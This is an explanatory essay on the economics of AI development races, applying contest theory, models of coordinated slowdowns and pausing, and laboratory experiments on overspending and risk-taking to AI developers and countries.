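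A firm's research lowers its rival's costs through the spillover, but it also makes the firm a tougher competitor. In their model, a firm's sales depend twice as strongly on its own costs as on its rival's. Research therefore helps the rival on balance only if more than half of the cost reduction spills over.

Firms that choose their research separately ignore this effect. If they choose it jointly but still compete for customers, they take it into account. For instance, suppose that the price falls by one for each unit sold, that production initially costs 100 less than the highest price anyone would pay, and that cutting one's own unit cost by x costs x² in research. Each firm's own research then reduces its unit cost by these amounts:

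| Part of the cost reduction that reaches the rival | Firms choose research separately | Firms choose research jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 25.7 | 16.8 |
| 50% | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 29.5 |
| 100% | 14.3 | 40 |

Planning research jointly leads rivals to do less of it when little of what each learns reaches the others, and more when most of it does. If AI developers can keep their methods secret, an agreement to plan research together could end a costly race but leave customers with worse products. If rivals quickly learn each other's methods anyway, the same agreement could lead to more research.

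### Published findings, open weights and safety research

A developer that publishes a finding helps rivals build their next model. This resembles the case where a quarter of effort reaches the other side, except that rivals get the help later. The publisher can use its finding first, and rivals still need chips to apply it. Publication may also spare rivals failed experiments, so it can reduce duplicated research as well as the incentive to race.

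A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and adapt the model. Open weights therefore give the loser a finished product, which raises the value of losing, and make it harder for the winner to charge for access. If this lowers the winner's prize from 100 to 80 while the loser gets 40, the stake falls to 40 and total spending to 20. However, weights reveal only part of how a developer trained the model, so they may help a rival less in building the next one.

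A developer that publishes safety research may want its rivals to use it. Suppose that an accident at either of two developers would harm both, that each unit of safety research costs 1, and that S units reduce each developer's expected loss by 4√S. One more unit then reduces each loss by about 2/√S. A developer that considers only its own loss wants the total to stop at 4 units, where this reduction equals the cost of a unit. Together, the developers would do best with 16 units.

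Free riding saves money in a race for a fixed prize, but when two developers both benefit from safety work, it leaves them worse off because the work they fail to pay for would have protected them both. Publishing safety research keeps them from paying for the same work twice, but it doesn't give either a reason to pay for enough of it. A developer may also keep some safety research secret because the findings make its own models more reliable and easier to sell.

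### When victory harms some of the winners

Members who would be harmed by their own coalition's victory may help its rival. *Contests between Two Groups for a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik, 2023) gives the example of towns competing for a housing development, where residents who would be worse off if their town won can help the other town.

Suppose coalition A contains a developer that would gain 60 if A won and a cloud company that would lose 30, because it sells a competing model. In coalition B, a developer would gain 20 if B won and another member would lose 10. If everyone's money is equally effective, A's developer has the most reason to support A, and A's cloud company has the most reason to support B. The developer spends 13.3, the cloud company spends 6.7, and nobody in B spends anything. A wins two times in three.

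Baik's model always has exactly two active players, one supporting each side, but both may belong to the same coalition. If the cloud company's money were only half as effective at helping B, B's developer would spend instead. The other possibilities are that a disaffected member of B supports A, or that both active players are trying to make their own coalitions lose.

In Baik and Lee's model, such members obstruct their own coalition instead of helping its rival, and the two active players always belong to different coalitions. If both oppose their own coalition's victory, the coalitions in effect compete to avoid winning. A dispute over where to put a noisy data centre could take this form.

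Total spending can therefore be a poor guide to how much a coalition wants to win, since some of its members may be paying to prevent a win. Both models assume that the losing coalition is unaffected, so they do not cover a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

### A danger that reaches both sides

Danger can reduce spending in a race but increase the developers' combined loss. Suppose that each unit spent in the basic contest causes an expected harm of 0.2 to each of the two developers. A developer counts the harm to itself, so each unit it spends reduces its payoff by 1.2. It stops spending when 100y/(x + y)² = 1.2, and total spending falls from 50 to 41.7. This spending causes a total harm of 16.7 to the two developers, so their combined loss rises from 50 to 58.3. They spend too much partly because each ignores the harm to the other.

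In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan separates this neglect of others' losses from the desire to win. In the paper's model, three laboratories divide their computing power among research on more capable AI, safety research and serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

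Working more slowly gives safety research more time. A laboratory weighs this benefit against the gain from finishing sooner. In Gan's main example, finishing a month earlier raises its expected payoff by 0.25% because it receives the money sooner, and by another 2.5% because it is more likely to win. Its own research causes only a third of the total danger, so it accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three laboratories would lower the total danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

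Under a common rule, all three slow down together. Nobody's chance of winning changes, so the laboratories lose only the 0.25% from being paid later. They accept another month if it lowers the danger by more than that. These are the results:

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
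| Speed no longer affects who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Speed affects who wins, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The gap in risk between racing and the common rule has two causes, the contest for the prize and each laboratory's failure to count all the danger it adds. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap. Removing it after laboratories already count all the danger they add eliminates only 39% of the original gap, and the average of the two figures is 65%. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to the prize, so the two causes reinforce each other.

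These figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories use half of their computing power for capability research, and set the strength of the contest to match. If the chance of catastrophe when racing is 25% instead, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%.

The model also measures the speed of development rather than spending. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months whether it races or not, so a common rule only moves chips from research to customers. This would slow development greatly but save nothing on chips. The research share under the common rule is extremely low partly because the laboratories' assumed payoff excludes both revenue from customers during the takeoff and the benefits to those customers.

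### Open source and restraint by one laboratory

In Gan's ideal form of open source, all laboratories publish every capability finding immediately. Progress by one moves all forward equally, so none can get ahead. Each laboratory's research also affects the danger and the arrival date in the same proportion, so it weighs the two as the common rule does. The laboratories therefore slow to the pace that rule would set, even without it. This resembles the earlier calculation in which all of each side's effort reaches the other.

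In practice, publication falls short of this ideal in three ways. Delays give the publisher a head start, laboratories can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use published work. The third is especially important for rival coalitions, because openness within one country might end the race among its laboratories but help another country catch up.

Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If one laboratory cuts its share to 10%, it achieves about 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. The three would not keep a voluntary promise to slow down, since each would gain by speeding up again.

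Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, if every laboratory raised the share of computing power it used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because the laboratories would also raise their capability research to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The model does not assess how well the audits would work.

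### When firms can stop for good

Rivals may also stop without a rule if each expects the other to follow. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they stop permanently. It assumes that only development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both have stopped, and they can keep profiting from what they have built.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, they will go no further than the point where the danger of advancing equals the proportional increase in profit a firm could get by advancing while its rival stood still. At that point, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to continue.

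In one of their examples, two firms that are level each gain profit at a rate of 30% a year from better technology and another 50% from taking customers from the other. The danger starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40%. The limit is the time t at which

0.2 · e^(0.4t) = 0.3 + 0.5,

which is about 3.5 years. If progress no longer took customers from the rival, they would stop after one year. With rivalry, at least one firm continues for about 1.9 years in every equilibrium, since even a firm whose rival had made no progress would go that far.

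The argument depends on each firm seeing the other stop. If firms learn this too slowly, one that stops falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which a catastrophe is eventually certain. If firms learn quickly enough, they always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first. They may therefore pass the limit, though the average overshoot is at most proportional to the delay.

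Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may never stop. If trust is low, they always race until a catastrophe occurs, but if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news does not always help, because it can encourage a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

### When firms can pause and resume

A permanent stop is a strong assumption. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can pause, slow down or speed up at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. The danger exists whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, even if that firm has paused. The firms can avoid the danger by advancing only as fast as safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

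Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed. A year of progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10%, so both firms' profits grow at 10% a year if they race. Let the danger be constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. There are three cases:

- If the danger is below 5% a year, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Pacing would cost each firm half of the 10% growth they get by racing together, which is more than the danger it avoids.
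- If the danger is between 5% and 10% a year, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but slowing down may not pay for a firm that expects its rival to race.
- If the danger is above 10% a year, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A leader that slows down alone gives up half of the 20% growth from its own progress, but avoids a greater danger.

In the middle case, the threat of a future race can keep the firms from starting one. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever once the other stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium. Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain.

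This threat works less well if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the example, firms that discount future profits at 15% a year and face a danger of 7% a year can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most 4.7 years. With a danger of 6%, the limit is 2.1 years. The exact limits depend on invented numbers, but they show why a smaller danger requires faster detection.

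Independent evaluators who can see a firm's unreleased models would shorten the delay, which could make pacing possible without anyone punishing firms directly. But in the example, even perfect information would not make permanent pacing an equilibrium if the danger is below 5%. Firms in this model also count only their own losses, so they may race when the danger to everyone else would justify slowing down.

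### Would a state pause out of self-interest?

Two models of competition between countries reach different conclusions about a pause. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), each country chooses normal or accelerated development. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, less than one half. If either country accelerates, the additional danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

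A country that accelerates while its rival develops normally raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but incurs c. If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2, acceleration raises the expected prize by 30. If c is below 30, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they face a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 30, normal development by both is also an equilibrium. If the loser keeps 40, so that B is 40, the threshold for c falls to 18.

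But mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium no matter how large c is. Once one country accelerates, both incur the full cost, so holding back would only reduce the other's chance of winning. A high cost therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways for countries to verify each other's restraint.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that the danger depends on how carefully the winner developed its AI. In their model, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winning country raced and zero if it paused. A country can therefore lower the danger by pausing even while its rival races, because it may still win.

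This assumption is what separates the two models. Roussel and colleagues stress that a catastrophe can cost a country more than victory is worth, but the RAND model allows that too. In theirs, a large enough cost makes pausing the best choice whatever the rival does. Their formulas give these results for two equally capable countries, a prize of 100 and their lower level of technological uncertainty:

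| What the loser keeps | Only racing is stable if a catastrophe costs less than | Only pausing is stable if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | 886 |
| 40 | 55 | 492 |

Between these values, both outcomes are stable, and the countries can reach the better one only if they trust each other. Sharing the winner's benefits makes a pause easier to sustain, just as it reduces spending in the basic contest.

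Unequal countries may choose differently. Suppose the loser gets nothing, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. The leader then does best by pausing, whether or not its rival does, but the weaker country races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

Two countries that "pause" in this model still compete, and one eventually wins safely, so the model describes slow, careful development better than a ban. The more realistic assumption about danger depends on what could go wrong. If the main risk is that the winner builds a badly controlled system, a careful winner can prevent it, but one country's restraint offers less protection if acceleration itself could cause a war or spread dangerous tools.

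Timing also affects whether countries can cooperate. In an extended version of the RAND model, countries choose between normal and accelerated development in each period until one of them builds human-level AI. When this is unlikely to happen soon, the profits from ordinary AI matter more than the final prize. Countries can then sustain cooperation if both would earn more in the meantime from normal development than from acceleration, because each risks losing those profits by starting a race.

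Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI. They cite public statements by researchers, American opinion polls, new government safety institutes and a 2023 declaration on AI risks by 28 countries. In their model, equally matched rivals pause without relying on trust only if they consider a catastrophe several times as bad as victory is good. The evidence they cite is good evidence of concern, but it does not show that governments hold this view.

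## What experiments show about spending in contests

Contest theory predicts how much rivals spend if each cares only about its own gain and calculates it correctly. Economists have tested these predictions on people since the 1980s, mostly in university laboratories. The experimenter sets the value of the prize and the rule for winning, so researchers can compare what people spend with the prediction, which they cannot do with the budgets of AI firms.

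### A typical experiment

In an experiment by the economist Roman Sheremeta, four people compete for a prize of 120 tokens, which they can exchange for money. Each starts with 60 tokens, decides how many to spend, and keeps the rest. Each person's chance of winning is their share of all the tokens spent, so this is the basic Tullock contest. They play for many rounds. Each should spend 120 · 3/16 = 22.5 tokens according to the formula for equal rivals.

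In most contest experiments, people spend more than theory predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of contests between individuals and found statistically significant overspending in 28. Average spending in the median study was 72% above the prediction, and overspending in the 28 studies ranged from 10% to 256%. In some of these studies, participants lost money on average.

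In the example of two developers and a prize of 100, overspending of 72% would raise total spending from 50 to 86. The 72% figure is probably too high for two rivals, because overspending grows with the number of people competing. Sheremeta estimates that two people with endowments as large as the prize, who face a new opponent each round, overspend by about 22%, which would bring total spending to 61. This estimate is rough because it comes from comparing only 30 studies that differ in many ways.

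An experiment by Lim and colleagues, which Sheremeta describes, varied the number of competitors. The totals below apply its overspending rates to a prize of 100.

| People competing | Predicted total | Overspending | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 30% | 65 |
| 4 | 75 | 61% | 121 |
| 9 | 88.9 | 230% | 293 |

In equilibrium, rivals never spend more than the prize on average, but nine people in a laboratory spent almost three times as much.

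The theory is much better at predicting what makes spending rise or fall. For example, people spend more when the highest spender always wins than when the outcome is a lottery. In a short 2018 survey, Sheremeta concludes that experiments support most predictions of this kind, including the discouragement effect. Overspending also doesn't occur in every type of contest, since average effort is close to the prediction in tournaments where the best performance wins but luck affects everyone's performance.

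### Coalitions whose members can punish each other

When every member of a winning coalition enjoys the whole prize, the theory predicts that four members together spend no more than one person would alone. *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) tested this by comparing contests between individuals with contests between coalitions of four. In another version, members of the same coalition could punish each other. In theory, the option to punish should make no difference, because punishing a partner costs money and a selfish member would not do it.

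Individuals spent more than predicted, coalitions spent substantially more than individuals, and coalitions whose members could punish each other spent the most. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta 2018), a survey, reports that spending in such experiments reached up to five times the predicted level, and up to nine times when members could punish each other. The survey lists 11 other studies that also found significant overspending by coalitions.

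To see how large these multiples are, suppose that victory is worth 100 to each of four members, or 400 to the coalition.

| | Each coalition spends | Both together spend |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction when members choose separately | 25 | 50 |
| Prediction for unitary coalitions | 100 | 200 |
| Five times the first prediction | 125 | 250 |
| Nine times the first prediction | 225 | 450 |

In theory, free riding cuts the two coalitions' combined spending from 200 to 50. At five times the prediction, they spend 250, more than theory predicts for two unitary coalitions. At nine times, they spend 450, more than victory is worth to all the winners combined. The claim that free riding limits waste therefore fails to predict how much real people will spend.

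Free riding still occurs. When members have different stakes, those with larger stakes spend more, and those with smaller stakes tend to rely on them. Members with the most to gain sometimes earn less than their partners, as the theory predicts. When only a coalition's smallest contribution counts, free riding almost disappears. So the incentive to free ride affects what people do, but much less than it would if they were selfish and made no mistakes.

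Coalitions also spend more when their members can talk to each other. Timothy Cason and colleagues found that this can lower everyone's earnings, yet coalitions consistently chose to communicate when given the choice. A coalition that can punish free riders does better than one that cannot, but both are worse off when both use punishment. Communication between rivals lowers spending, often to nearly zero in Cason's experiments.

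### Larger coalitions usually win

Laboratory experiments have not supported Olson's group-size paradox, which predicts that smaller groups can beat larger ones. In an experiment by Tamar Kugler and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, three people compete against five. If the winners split the prize equally, theory predicts that members of the smaller coalition will spend 7.8 each and members of the larger one 2.8 each. The smaller coalition would then spend 23.4 against 14 and win about 62% of the time, but the larger coalition was actually more likely to win. The larger coalition also did better in all the other experiments on unequal size in Sheremeta's survey, including some with one person against two or four.

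Small errors could produce this result even if nobody felt any loyalty. If each of the eight people spent 5 more than predicted, the coalition of three would spend 38.4 and the coalition of five would spend 39. The larger coalition has more members to make such errors, and since nobody can spend less than zero, people whose predicted spending is very low are more likely to err upwards. A coalition of ten AI firms may therefore get little advantage from its numbers if each firm calculates carefully.

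### Sharing rules and voluntary alliances

Three studies compared rewarding members in proportion to their contributions with splitting the reward equally, and all found higher individual spending under proportional rewards, as predicted. In Kugler's experiment, the predicted spending under proportional rewards is 32.8 for every member, more than four times the prediction for even the smaller coalition's members under an equal split.

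*Group contest in a coopetitive setup*, a paper from the Hungarian research centre KRTK, tests the opposite incentive. Members of the winning coalition share the prize in inverse proportion to their spending, so those who spent less receive more. In a basic Tullock contest between two evenly matched coalitions of three, a member that spends 1% more raises its coalition's chance of winning by about a sixth of 1%, but reduces its own share of the prize by about two thirds of 1%. It should therefore try to spend less than its partners.

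Participants spent less than under an equal split but still overspent considerably. Those who contributed more in a separate public goods game also spent more in the contest, which suggests that spending partly reflects a general willingness to cooperate. But a standard measure of concern for others did not consistently predict spending, and neither did attitudes to risk or competitiveness.

Most experiments assign people to coalitions. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let participants choose whether to form one, and according to Sheremeta this raised spending further. Voluntary partners may therefore free ride less than the theory assumes, which would make it less puzzling that alliances form. But people who choose to join may already be more cooperative, in which case the choice itself does not make them more loyal.

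### Why people overspend

The simplest explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta tested this by asking participants to compete for a prize of zero and telling them they would still pay for whatever they spent. More than 40% spent something, and these people also tended to spend more when the prize was 120 tokens (a moderate correlation of 0.31). Some may have spent tokens only because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, or because they did not understand the game.

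If a person values winning itself at w, they should compete as though the prize were larger by w. For this to explain overspending of 72%, a person competing for a prize of 100 would have to value the enjoyment of winning at another 72. Probably few people value winning a laboratory lottery that much, so enjoyment is unlikely to explain all of the excess.

Mistakes explain some other findings better. Sheremeta ran his four-person contest with endowments of 60 and 40 tokens. Both exceed the predicted spending of 22.5, so the endowment should not matter. People choosing at random would spend 30 on average with the larger endowment and 20 with the smaller one. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0. This shows how much measured overspending can depend on the design, though it does not prove that people chose at random, and a larger endowment also makes them richer. The two studies without significant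 overspending both gave people few tokens relative to the prize.

Errors also have a fairly small effect on expected gains. In the contest between two equal developers, if one spends 50 instead of 25 while its rival stays at 25, its expected gain falls from 25 to 16.7. People who see only whether they won or lost may take a long time to notice such a difference. When experimenters divide the prize in proportion to spending instead of drawing one winner, people spend closer to the predicted amount. Misjudging the rival is a less convincing explanation for overspending by two equal players, because the best reply to any amount the other might spend is at most 25.

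Some people may care about doing better than their rival as well as about their own earnings. Suppose each of two developers wants only to maximize its gain minus the other's. Winning rather than losing then raises this difference by 200, because the developer gets the prize of 100 and its rival doesn't. Each spends a quarter of 200, or 50, so their combined spending equals the whole prize. Most people presumably care about their own money too, so the effect would be smaller. In one study that Sheremeta cites, estimates for 67% of participants were consistent with wanting to outdo the others.

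These motives apply to individuals as well as coalitions, so they do not directly explain why coalitions overspend more. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) attribute conflict between coalitions to parochial altruism, which combines generosity towards one's own side with hostility towards the other. They measured willingness to cooperate and spending on conflict separately, and concluded that they could rule out competing explanations. Sheremeta is more cautious, since most studies find generosity within coalitions but hostility towards outsiders is less common.

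Loyalty alone would have to be implausibly strong to explain the largest multiples of predicted spending. For a coalition of four to spend five times the prediction, each member would have to value a partner's gain about a third more than its own. If members also overspend by 72%, as individuals do, they need to value a partner's gain at only 64% of their own.

Mistakes alone can push spending far above the predicted level, even if members feel no loyalty to their coalition. Suppose victory is worth 100 to each of a coalition's four members, and each spends a random amount from an endowment of 100. The coalition then spends 200 on average, eight times the prediction. But random choices do not explain why punishment and communication within a coalition raise spending. Those effects probably depend on members having some concern for the coalition or for what their partners think.

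### Risk-taking in an experimental AI race

Two experiments from 2026 use a game explicitly about AI development. They measure risky choices rather than money spent, so they cannot show how much of a prize's value rivals would spend competing for it. They are more relevant to whether rivals sacrifice safety for speed.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online, 340 of whom completed the study. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

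A setback could wipe out all of a winner's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, compared with 64% when it was 10%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that a maximum of 90% would lead to safer choices than 60%.

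One possible reason is that a tiny lead wins the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and can expect to earn about 103 when the maximum risk is 60%, and 99 when it is 90%. The maximum risk makes little difference to a player who takes only one risk.

The comparison with the 10% condition is weaker evidence, because the researchers added that condition later. About 69% of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. A separate test of participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices in the race.

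The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so, after allowing for race position and the participant's own previous choice. This exploratory analysis does not prove that one choice caused the other, since both players were reacting to everything that had happened before.

The finding in the title, that people take more risks when they fall behind, is less secure. It appears most clearly when both players have just chosen Safe. In that case, each step a player is behind raises their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in the most detailed analysis, but the effect is barely statistically significant. A simpler analysis gives a weak result in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that risk-taking can spread between rivals than that the trailing player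 starts it. It also provides little evidence about catastrophes that harm everyone, because a setback affected only the player who had taken the risk.

Han and Fernández Domingos also worked on a comparison with AI players, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which had seven language models play the same race and extended it to as many as five players. The researchers first checked whether the models understood the game. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the race or miscalculated expected earnings. Supplying the correct arithmetic, or changing only the labels of the possible answers, could change what a model did.

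Models that chose Unsafe equally often could still respond very differently to risk, to their opponents and to being behind. Adding players had no consistent effect across models. These results apply only to the models and instructions that Pham and colleagues tested, but they are a good reason not to use language models in place of people in contest experiments.

### Small stakes and large budgets

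Experiments with students playing for a few dollars can tell us something about how boards and governments behave, but the percentages by which the students overspend are unlikely to carry over. If the pleasure of winning is worth a fixed dollar or two, it could greatly increase spending on a $2 prize but would not matter for one worth billions. If it grows with the prize, because leadership in AI brings fame or national prestige, it could matter just as much. Anyone who counted only profits, and not prestige, would then underestimate how much rivals are willing to spend.

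The boards of AI developers can hire analysts to avoid simple arithmetic errors. However, a developer has to guess the value of leadership and may get only a few chances to learn, whereas a student in an experiment knows exactly what the prize is worth and can learn over many rounds. Developers could therefore make either smaller or larger mistakes than students do.

Participants also spend less in contests when they have earned their endowment than when the experimenter gives it to them, and less when they receive it gradually than as a lump sum. Executives who spend shareholders' money, or founders who have just raised billions, may resemble participants with a large free endowment. But investors can withdraw support from a firm that keeps losing money, while laboratory participants usually receive new tokens whatever they did before. A government can keep spending for longer than a firm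 because it can raise taxes.

In most of these experiments, spending produces nothing, so overspending is wasteful for the participants by design. In 1993, Ido Erev and colleagues instead used real work in an orange grove. Teams that competed for a bonus picked 35% more fruit. Their output tended to rise over time, while the output of people who were not competing tended to fall. If AI developers are similarly eager to beat their rivals, some of their additional spending may also produce something useful, which experiments with tokens cannot measure.
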